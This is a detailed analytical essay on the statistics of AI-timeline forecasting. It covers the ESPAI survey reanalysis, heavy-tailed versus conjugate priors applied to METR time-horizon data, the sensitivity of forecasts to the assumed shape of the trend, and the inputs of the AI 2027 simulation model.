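The first row differs from the others in its milestone, its curves and its average, so the gap between 2047 and 2073 doesn't measure the effect of any one choice. The table still lets us partly separate the effects. In 2110 the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at 50%, so an equally weighted mean of the two would be at 65%. Adamczewski's curve passes 80% seven years before the HLMI curve does. Pooling can't have caused that, because a mean of two curves always lies between them. Since the interpolated curves made little difference, nearly all of the effect must come from using the median. The median also lowers the probabilities for early years. In 2048 the pooled mean would be at about 35%, while his curve gives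 20%.

In 2073 the pooled mean would be somewhere between 35% and 65%, so the 50% date, in the middle of the curve, could easily be similar with either average. The forum post *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* quoted the reanalysis at length. The timelines are longer if one compares 2073 with 2047, but mainly because FAOL now counts as much as HLMI.

Adamczewski tends to be less confident in the changes that affect the numbers more. He has high confidence that the interpolated curves are an improvement but rates their effect as minimal. He rates the effect of using the median instead of the mean as high but has very low confidence that it is better. He is surest about showing how far respondents disagree, which is a change to the presentation. The middle half of the pooled curves ranges from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Earlier plots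 showed a narrow 95% confidence interval around the mean curve. That interval measures how precisely the survey estimates the mean, and it shrinks as more people answer, however much they disagree. An interval covering 95% of the respondents' curves would fill almost the whole plot.

### What later publications kept

The reanalysis appeared in December 2024 with AI Impacts' support. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends it, and Adamczewski wrote that the project planned to use his code for future rounds. Ten months later, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the 2023 results, which still uses gamma fits and the mean, and reports HLMI and FAOL separately.

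The fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, also seems to have kept the milestones separate. Portfolio reports 50% dates of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, with no pooled figure. The dates don't show which family the analysts fitted, but judging by the 2023 data, that choice probably matters little. Whether they switched from the mean to the median matters more. In 2023 the median answers for HLMI gave 50% points of 20 and 40 years in the two question formats, while the mean curves gave 17 and 34. A switch would add roughly three to six years, enough to mask or produce a change as large as the drop from 2047 to 2042.

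Portfolio gives HLMI dates of 2059 for the 2022 survey and 2047 for the 2023 survey, each within a year of the date that the gamma fits and the mean had produced. If AI Impacts had recalculated the whole series with medians, 2047 should have become a later year. Either the project kept the mean, in which case the five-year drop compares dates calculated the same way, or it placed a date from a new calculation beside the old published dates.

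## What happens when AI progress surprises the prior?

ESPAI's averages hide most errors in the tails of experts' priors, but those errors matter when an analyst updates one expert's prior on data far from what the expert expected. The tail of the prior then determines how far the expert's estimate moves towards the data. Under a conjugate prior, the estimate moves the same fraction of the way however large the surprise is.

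### A fixed fraction of the distance

Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, proved this for a broad class of data models that includes the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions. Suppose the analyst wants to know the mean of the process that generates the data. With a conjugate prior, his posterior mean is

(n₀ × prior mean + n × data mean) / (n₀ + n),

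where n is the number of observations and n₀ is a number he fixes when he chooses the prior. Diaconis and Ylvisaker suggest thinking of n₀ as a prior sample size. In Laplace's rule it is 2, for one virtual success and one virtual failure. Nothing in the weights depends on how far apart the two means are.

They also proved that if the data can take any value in some interval, only conjugate priors give a linear update of this kind. (If the data are the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, some other priors do too.) An analyst can therefore test whether any conjugate prior suits an expert by asking her what she would conclude from two imaginary results, one mildly surprising and one wildly surprising. If she would move halfway towards the first and nearly all the way towards the second, no conjugate prior represents her beliefs.

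### An expert who expected seven months

In its first study of time horizons, METR found that they had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Suppose an expert's best guess for the current doubling time is seven months, and her prior on its natural logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. She is then 95% sure that the doubling time is between 5.8 and 8.5 months.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. If that is a 95% interval, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.104 on the log scale. (Some of the same models lie behind both figures, so a real analyst would have to avoid counting them twice.)

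A standard check, which the statistician George Box proposed in 1980, calculates the probability under the prior of data at least this extreme. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes software that runs this check for clinical trials and by default reports a conflict when the probability is below 5%. Here the gap between prior and data is 0.488 on the log scale. That is 3.4 times their combined standard deviation of 0.144, which gives a probability of about 1 in 1,400.

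With a normal prior, this warning has no effect on the posterior. Each source's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, which gives 52% to the prior and 48% to the data, and the posterior estimate is 5.5 months. Its 95% range runs from 4.8 to 6.4 months, which excludes both the expert's seven months and METR's 4.3. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) calls this kind of compromise unrealistic, because the posterior conflicts with both sources. The expert's standard deviation still falls from 0.1 to 0.072, so she becomes as certain as she would have if the data had confirmed her guess.

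### A prior that gives way

The *Student-t* distribution is a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails. Its degrees of freedom determine how heavy the tails are. It is the *Cauchy* distribution at one degree of freedom, with tails so heavy that it has no mean, and it approaches the normal as the degrees of freedom increase. If the expert's prior for the doubling time is a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, centred on seven months with a scale of 0.1, METR's data move her estimate to 4.7 months. She would then expect to wait 47 months, instead of 55, for a milestone ten doublings away.

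The two priors differ in how strongly they resist being pulled away from the centre. At a distance of x scale units, the slope of the log density is x for the normal and

4x / (3 + x²)

for this Student-t. The normal's resistance keeps growing with distance. The Student-t's peaks at about 1.2, less than two units from the centre, and has fallen to about 0.5 at eight units.

The table shows the posterior doubling time, in months, for three possible results. The last row uses METR's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. METR gives no interval for that figure, so every row uses the relative error of the estimate for models since 2023.

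| Doubling time in the data | Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | Normal, standard deviation 0.2 | Student-t, scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023) | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 2.9 months (models since 2024) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

On the log scale, the first normal prior moves the expert's estimate 48% of the way to the data in every row, while the Student-t moves it 54%, 81% and 94% of the way. The Student-t also leaves her less certain when the data conflict with her prior. With the estimate since 2023, her posterior standard deviation is 0.112, compared with 0.072 under the normal. The greater uncertainty seems right for someone whose best guess has just failed badly.

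Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 did early theoretical work on conflicts between the prior and the data, for a single unknown location parameter. As the conflict grows, a model with suitable heavy tails partly or wholly rejects either the prior or the data. This is useful in medical statistics because results from old trials sometimes do not apply to a new one. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes discarding a prior that conflicts with the data as desirable in most settings. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi go further and say that light-tailed conjugate priors "may be called 'dogmatic'".

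The theory is less complete for the models that forecasters use. O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as those in routine use. Even a straight trend line is harder to analyze than a single location, because it has both an intercept and a slope. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) shows that Student-t priors on the coefficients can't resolve every conflict that may arise in a regression, and proposes priors with heavier tails.

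### One set of answers, several posteriors

An analyst can't simply ask the expert what shape the tails of her distribution have. Fúquene and colleagues note that prior information may be highly informative about a distribution's centre and spread but is very weak about its tails. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (Gosling, 2018) gives the example of an expert whose median and quartiles exactly match a standard normal curve. A Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom and a Cauchy pass through the same three points.

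Gosling then adds the expert's 10% and 90% points, which would separate the curves if she could state them exactly. But people usually give probabilities only to about the nearest 5%, so Gosling allows each stated percentile to be off by 2.5 points and each value by 0.05. Almost any symmetric curve with one peak then fits all five judgements. For example, a Cauchy with a scale of 0.54 stays within both tolerances, but it gives a 7% chance of a value more than 4.9 of the normal's standard deviations from the centre, while the normal gives about one in a million.

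METR's estimate since 2023 is 4.9 prior standard deviations from seven months. If this Cauchy, suitably rescaled, replaces the expert's normal prior, her posterior is 4.5 months instead of 5.5. A Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom and the same 10%, 50% and 90% points as the normal gives 4.8 months. Most AI forecasters state only those three quantiles, which don't determine whether the posterior should be 4.8 or 5.5 months.

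Gosling recommends checking how much the results depend on the tail and showing the expert what the fitted curve implies. He suspects that the tail often makes little difference, except when there are no data or the data are far from the prior. According to Penn, the US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks drug companies, in its 2026 draft guidance, to show that a trial's conclusions hold under other reasonable priors.

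### How expert forecasts turned out

AI progress has also surprised real forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that language models scored significantly higher than both groups forecast on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did.

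The record for 2025 is better. Epoch AI compared median forecasts with end-of-year results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, where the forecast of 62% was 20 points too low.

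Forecasts of the following years may be falling behind again. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its LEAP panel was substantially underestimating progress. In a later wave, the institute found that the panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

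The errors have gone in both directions. ESPAI's 2016 respondents expected about twice as many milestones by the start of 2022 as researchers reached. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports mixed results for its author's predictions for that year. A low-end prediction was that AI would solve the hardest problem in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems scored full marks in July. A high-end prediction, that AI would make an excellent text adventure or visual novel from a one-paragraph request, had not come true.

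This evidence is more useful for judging the middle of the forecasts than their width. Someone whose median was 20 points too low may have given a wide range that included the result, or may have been almost certain of a lower score. Where the result falls in the person's whole distribution is more informative. In mid-2022, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published distributions for benchmark scores a year later. By his own account, the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. Both are well inside his ranges, but two results can't establish that the ranges had the right width.

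### Was the curve wrong, or the expert?

When a result lands far out in the tail of a fitted curve, either the expert's range was too narrow or the analyst's curve had too thin a tail. One surprise isn't enough to tell which. In the table of posteriors, doubling the normal prior's standard deviation gives almost the same answer for data of 4.3 months as switching to a Student-t. The two remedies differ for other data. The wider normal gives the expert's opinion less weight than the Student-t does at six months, which is only a mild surprise, and more weight at 2.9 months.

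With many forecasts, an analyst can separate the causes in two steps:

1. Count how often results fall outside the experts' stated ranges. Two results in ten should fall outside a range from the 10% to the 90% quantile. The count uses only the numbers the experts gave, so no choice of curve can excuse a bad one. If the results are independent, five or more out of ten would happen to well-calibrated experts only about 3% of the time.
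2. See how far outside the range the results fall. Half of those above the 90% quantile should lie below the curve's 95% quantile. For a normal curve, the 95% quantile is 28% further from the median than the 90% quantile, while for a Cauchy it is about twice as far away. If about the right number of results fall outside but most of them are well beyond a normal curve's 95% quantile, the experts' ranges were sound and the tail was too thin.

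This assumes that the curve passes through the expert's points. If it doesn't, the false certainty may come from the analyst's fit, as it did when ESPAI's gamma fits turned a 90% chance into 99.98%.

The second step needs far more data than the first, since the result falls outside the range for only a fifth of good forecasts. Benchmark results are also far from independent. A few strong models can push MATH, MMLU and QuALITY scores above everyone's forecasts in the same year, which is closer to one surprise than three.

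Long-range forecasts give even less evidence. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises the tournament's forecasts of when an advanced AI system would arrive. To qualify, a single system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

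| Group | 5% date | 50% date | 95% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |

If such a system appeared by the start of 2028, it would fall outside the superforecasters' range whichever curve the analyst had chosen. A lognormal through their first two dates would have given it a chance of about 1 in 700, and a log-logistic about 1 in 200. The choice of distribution affects how surprising the result looks, but the error would be in the dates the superforecasters gave.

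For the tournament's benchmarks, the experts' judgement also seems more likely to be at fault. Most forecasters' medians were too low, and giving a forecast a fatter tail while keeping its stated quantiles would not change its median. Their ranges may also have been too narrow, but showing that would require knowing how many results fell outside each person's range.

### When the data are wrong

An expert with a heavy-tailed prior also updates more on bad data, and METR's revision of its own figures shows how large the effect can be. Using an older set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, with an interval of 129 to 211. From that estimate, the expert with the normal prior would have reached 6.3 months and the expert with the Student-t prior 6.2. The new set of tasks lowered the normal-prior estimate to 5.5 months and the Student-t estimate to 4.7, nearly twice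 as large a change.

These estimates differ because METR changed its measurement, not because the pace of AI progress since 2023 changed. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and re-estimated fewer models. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks that their mix of difficulty differs slightly from the old one. If METR is right that the new tasks are better, the Student-t expert gains by following the data closely. If the new mix exaggerates the trend, the error has moved her almost twice as far as the other expert.

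The published interval doesn't cover this risk. METR calculates it by resampling its tasks and runs, which shows how much the estimate would vary with other tasks of the same kind. Resampling can't show how the estimate would change with a different kind of task, or whether the trend has the assumed shape. Human completion times are another weakness, since METR measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

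An analyst who distrusts the measurements more than the expert can give the heavy tail to the measurement error instead. With a normal prior and a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom, METR's 131 days give a posterior of 6.4 months, because the conflict now reduces the weight on the data rather than on the prior. If both the prior and the error have Student-t tails, the posterior has two peaks, near 6.5 and 4.7 months, with a shallow dip between them. The average of this posterior is no more useful than the compromise from the normal prior, because the analyst still has to find out whether the expert or the measurement was wrong.

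## How much do forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the trend?

The expert who expected a seven-month doubling time assumed that every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, so she had only one number to revise. This assumption matters little for a forecast of the next few months, but it can shift the date by years when the forecast is for a horizon thousands of times longer than today's.

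### From task results to a straight line

METR's original method, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe, has two steps. In the first, they fit a logistic curve to each AI system's results on tasks that take people between one second and thirty hours:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, and h and β are the fitted parameters. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, which makes its 80% horizon about 70 minutes.

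In the second step, Kwa and colleagues plot the logarithm of each horizon against the system's release date and fit a straight line. For 2019 to 2025, the line gives the seven-month doubling time (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). When extended, it reaches a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The interval for the doubling time comes from resampling tasks and runs, so it doesn't include uncertainty about whether the trend is a straight line.

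Analysts still extrapolate in straight lines. *The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends straight lines to horizons of up to a working year. Its bands show only how the result varies with the choice of AI systems. The paper describes its dates as an extrapolation that holds if the trend continues.

### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, merged the two steps into one Bayesian model and then varied the trend. The model comes from *item response theory*, which examiners use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human time, plus a random amount, because two one-hour tasks may not be equally hard for an AI system. A system's ability depends on its release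 date through one of four trends:

- a linear trend, which means steady exponential growth in the time horizon
- a quadratic trend, which lets growth accelerate
- a power law, which can bend either way
- a saturating S-curve, which has a ceiling

All four trends fit METR's data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about equally well. Each had a Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.067. But the trends gave very different mean dates for reaching two time horizons at 50% success (95% intervals in brackets).

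| Trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

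Moss connects the 125-year horizon with the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. The linear and quadratic trends give dates 10 months apart for a horizon of one month of work and 31 months apart for 125 years. The quadratic trend's mean date for 125 years is a year and a half before the start of the linear trend's 95% interval, so someone who chose the linear trend and accurately reported its interval would still be far too sure of the date.

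Moss's other measure of fit is how well a model predicts a result left out of the data when results from the same period are kept in. A trend can score well on this measure and still forecast poorly several years past the last observation, so the equal scores are less surprising than they look.

The power law bent upwards in Moss's fit, so under that model the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth. Moss also tried a trend with a *finite-time singularity*, in which ability becomes infinite on some date. The posterior for the date hardly moved from the prior, so the data gave almost no information about such a singularity. Moss had let AI coding tools choose the priors, thought they looked reasonable and did not test others, so a singularity date taken from this model would mostly reflect the tools' guess.

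Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's paper, replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier years. He guessed that a line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best over the whole range. Moss refitted all four trends to the longer record, and they still scored about the same. But the longer record has a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which no single smooth trend fits well. Moss thinks it is probably better to leave the early systems out, which is defensible but removes the evidence that trends can break.

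### The disputed 80% horizons

Moss's post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The claim depends on what "80% success at one hour" means. A *typical* horizon refers to a task of average difficulty for its length, while a *marginal* horizon refers to a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Suppose a system solves a one-hour task of average difficulty 80% of the time, the easier half of one-hour tasks 95% of the time, and the harder half 47% of the time. It then solves a random one-hour task 71% of the time. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the higher success rate on easier tasks offsets the lower rate on harder ones.

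Moss found that difficulty varies so widely that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. With this spread, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and its marginal 80% horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

Kwa objected that METR's figures are closer to marginal horizons, because METR fits its logistic curve to every task of a given length, not to an average one. Moss withdrew the claim that METR measures typical horizons, but doubted that its method matches either definition. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal definition is the right one, but his own Bayesian model gave recent systems 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had overstated the spread in difficulty by including tasks whose human times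 are only estimates, which made errors in the estimates look like differences in difficulty.

Nobody in the exchange settled which level is right, but the disagreement has a limited effect on dates. Moss's two figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differ by a factor of 26, which is 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. This moves the linear trend's date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success from December 2032 to August 2034. Under the quadratic trend, the date moves by only 10 months because later doublings take less time. The 26-fold difference in level shifts the date less than replacing the linear trend with the quadratic one does.

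### A penalty that was a prior

METR's own fits contained a prior until March 2026. A research note by Barry, which METR published that month, explains that the software had not been choosing the h and β that made the data most probable. For each system it maximised

C × ℓ(h, β) − β²,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar tasks, and C was 10. The second term penalises steep curves.

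Dividing the expression by C doesn't change where its maximum lies, so the software was in effect maximising ℓ − β²/C. Now suppose an analyst gives β a normal prior with mean zero and variance s². The logarithm of its density is −β²/(2s²) plus a constant, and by Bayes' rule the log posterior is

ℓ(h, β) − β²/(2s²) + constant,

if the prior on log h is flat. The two expressions have the same maximum when s² = C/2. METR's estimates were therefore the most probable values under a normal prior centred on zero slope. A zero slope means that a system does equally well on three-second and thirty-hour tasks, which nobody believes.

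If the curve is too shallow, a strong system's 50% horizon will be too long. Suppose the data show that a system solves 80% of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, its success rate falls to 50% at about 10 hours. With a slope of 0.55, only 8% lower, that happens at 12.4 hours. The penalty also tended to shorten the horizons of weak systems, so it made the trend steeper.

METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the equivalent prior's standard deviation a hundred times larger and the prior's effect negligible. The change lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the penalty had raised them by up to a quarter. An increase of a quarter is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at Moss's rate.

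Barry then tried pulling each system's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions for task families left out of the fit kept improving as he pulled harder, until every system shared one slope. This shared-slope version predicted better than any other curve he tried. A strong prior on the slope evidently helps, but METR should have centred it on the average slope rather than on zero.

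### A dozen curves for Claude Opus 4.6

The logistic curve is also sensitive to careless failures on very short tasks. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so even a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

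He compared a dozen ways of fitting the success rates. They included logistic curves with a small built-in failure rate, a Cauchy curve with much thicker tails, a Weibull curve that treats failure like death in survival analysis, and nonparametric methods such as splines and rolling averages. For Opus 4.6, the estimated time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. The choice mattered less for most other systems, whose horizons are further from the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

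Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. METR's confidence intervals, which account for that choice, often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Removing the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the system had done very well on a handful of research-engineering tasks. The estimates of how long tasks take humans also contain errors. Barry calculates that about 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, and correcting for such errors might lower the 12-hour figure by 25% to 40%.

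These uncertainties matter a lot for judging what Opus 4.6 can do, but less for forecasting dates, since a factor of two in the horizon is one doubling, or about four months. Kwa and colleagues also trust the trend's slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the systems' horizons together. An error that grows with task length is more serious. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa passed on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the estimated times of the longer tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

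### A sigmoid and its turning point

Forecasts can also assume that the trend will level off. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, gains most per month at its inflection point and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani estimated that the inflection point was on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. METR had also tried a sigmoid but found an inflection point far in the future.

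Much of this difference probably comes from how they measured error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised it in the horizon's logarithm. A 20% error on a three-hour horizon, or 36 minutes, adds 1,296 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two-second horizon adds about 0.1. The sigmoid therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison. They also tested all the curves on the same data used to fit them.

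Later systems are strong evidence against the June 2025 inflection point. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, and METR had measured o3, released seven weeks earlier, at 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be near four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, though with an interval from under two hours to over twenty. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. It was measured on newer tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but an increase of that size is far too small to explain the gap. Even Barry's lowest corrected figure for Opus 4.6, which also leaves out the public tasks, is over five hours.

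Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at 50% success and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%, so its results do not refute a straight line.

Ge and colleagues' other model has fared better, mainly because it is harder to test. It multiplies one sigmoid for basic language-model ability by another for reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem in steps before answering. In the fit, the first sigmoid's inflection point was in November 2024, and the second's was projected for 6 June 2026. The model's projections were similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. By then METR's measurements had nearly reached the top of their usable range. METR's plot ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, and *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving out systems with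 horizons above 16 hours. It would be hard to tell from this data whether progress had plateaued far above that level.

Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to replace it. Their argument for a product of sigmoids is better than the date they get from a single sigmoid. If each new technique speeds progress up and then fades, overall progress looks exponential for as long as new techniques keep arriving. Forecasters can't determine whether another will arrive by fitting past horizons better, because that depends on AI research.

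### Testing the shapes on later systems

A fairer test is to fit each curve to the data up to some date and score its predictions for later systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight shapes this way, from a single line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch moved the cut-off forward one observation at a time and mainly compared prediction errors over the six months after each cut-off.

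Epoch found that two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on METR's time horizons and two other measures. The reasoning line starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. A single line fit best on a fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools.

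This is decent evidence against one unbroken line since 2023, at least in programming and mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about future progress. Progress continues at a steady pace under the pair of lines and speeds up under the accelerating curves, but six months is too short for the two to separate clearly. Also, no one could have drawn the second line before the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024.

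The choice of trend can more than double a one-year forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast of the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026, made when Opus 4.5 still led with about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and the author raised the median to 24 in case the faster recent trend was the right one. Starting from five hours, doubling every seven months gives 16 hours after a year, while doubling every 4.3 months gives 35. Opus 4.6 later reached 12 hours, which is more than half of the doublings needed to get from five hours to the author's median.

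### What a doubling measures

The shape of the trend also depends on the scale. In its logistic curves, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimate this relationship from the data, using a flexible curve shared by 26 AI systems. They found it close to straight overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

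Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic that had done best in Barry's comparison. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. A system's horizon can rise sharply as it crosses the flat stretch without any unusual gain in ability, so a bend in METR's plot may come from the tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability on a suitable scale instead of its horizon, the points almost coincided with METR's original ones.

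Another choice of measure changes the trend far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers. At that task length, the system's success curve crosses the human one. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. When the two curves have nearly the same slope, a small improvement in the system moves the crossing point a long way, so some of the rapid growth may come from the geometry of the curves.

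The relationship between a task's length and its difficulty is unknown for tasks far longer than the present ones. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, while 125 years of work is about 250,000 hours, more than 8,000 times as long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the near-straight relationship should continue for longer tasks. Even if AI ability grew exactly as expected, AI would reach the 125-year horizon earlier if the relationship had another flat stretch, and later if it had a steep one.

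Kwa doubts that such horizons have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, but most human projects that last months involve other people. A three-year horizon could mean that a system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. AI systems could reach these two abilities at quite different dates, and METR has no tasks to distinguish them.

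## What do simulation models of AI timelines assume about their inputs?

Someone who extrapolates time horizons is unsure how fast the horizon doubles now, whether later doublings will take less time, and how long a horizon the milestone requires. *Monte Carlo simulation* combines these uncertainties into one distribution of dates. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, runs the model's equations with those values, and records when the milestone arrives. After several thousand runs, the share that reach the milestone by 2030 is the forecast probability of reaching it by then.

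The forecaster has to pick a family of distributions for each input and decide whether to draw the inputs independently, but she doesn't have to pick a family for the arrival date. The model's equations determine how much her choices affect that date.

### The inputs of the AI 2027 model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, describe the model behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. It forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. The simpler of their two methods extends METR's 80% time horizon until it is long enough for such a coder. These are Lifland's inputs, in working time for the horizons (2,000 hours to a year) and in calendar time for the rest:

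| Input | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | none |
| Time horizon required | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' internal systems over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Every input with an interval is lognormal, so the two ends of the interval determine the whole distribution, and the median is their geometric mean. For the doubling time, that median is 4.7 months, slightly more than the stated 4.5. Lifland would have preferred an even fatter right tail for the horizon needed on real work, but he expected growth at such long horizons to be so fast that the difference would hardly matter.

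Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and 10% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% longer. Nikola Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, and he thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Let T be the first doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

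T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1, or 10T. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, which is 45 months if T is 4.5 months. Counted from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months as

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/T)^(−6.58),

where H₀ is the starting horizon. H₀ does not affect the date at which the bracket reaches zero.

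The 80% interval for T, from 2.5 to 9 months, becomes an interval of 25 to 90 months for the date of infinity, or April 2027 to September 2032. Multiplying a lognormal by ten leaves its shape unchanged, so the uncertainty about this date is the uncertainty about the current doubling time, multiplied by ten. Half of the runs with this curve, or more than a fifth of all Lifland's runs, reach infinity by early 2029, even before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

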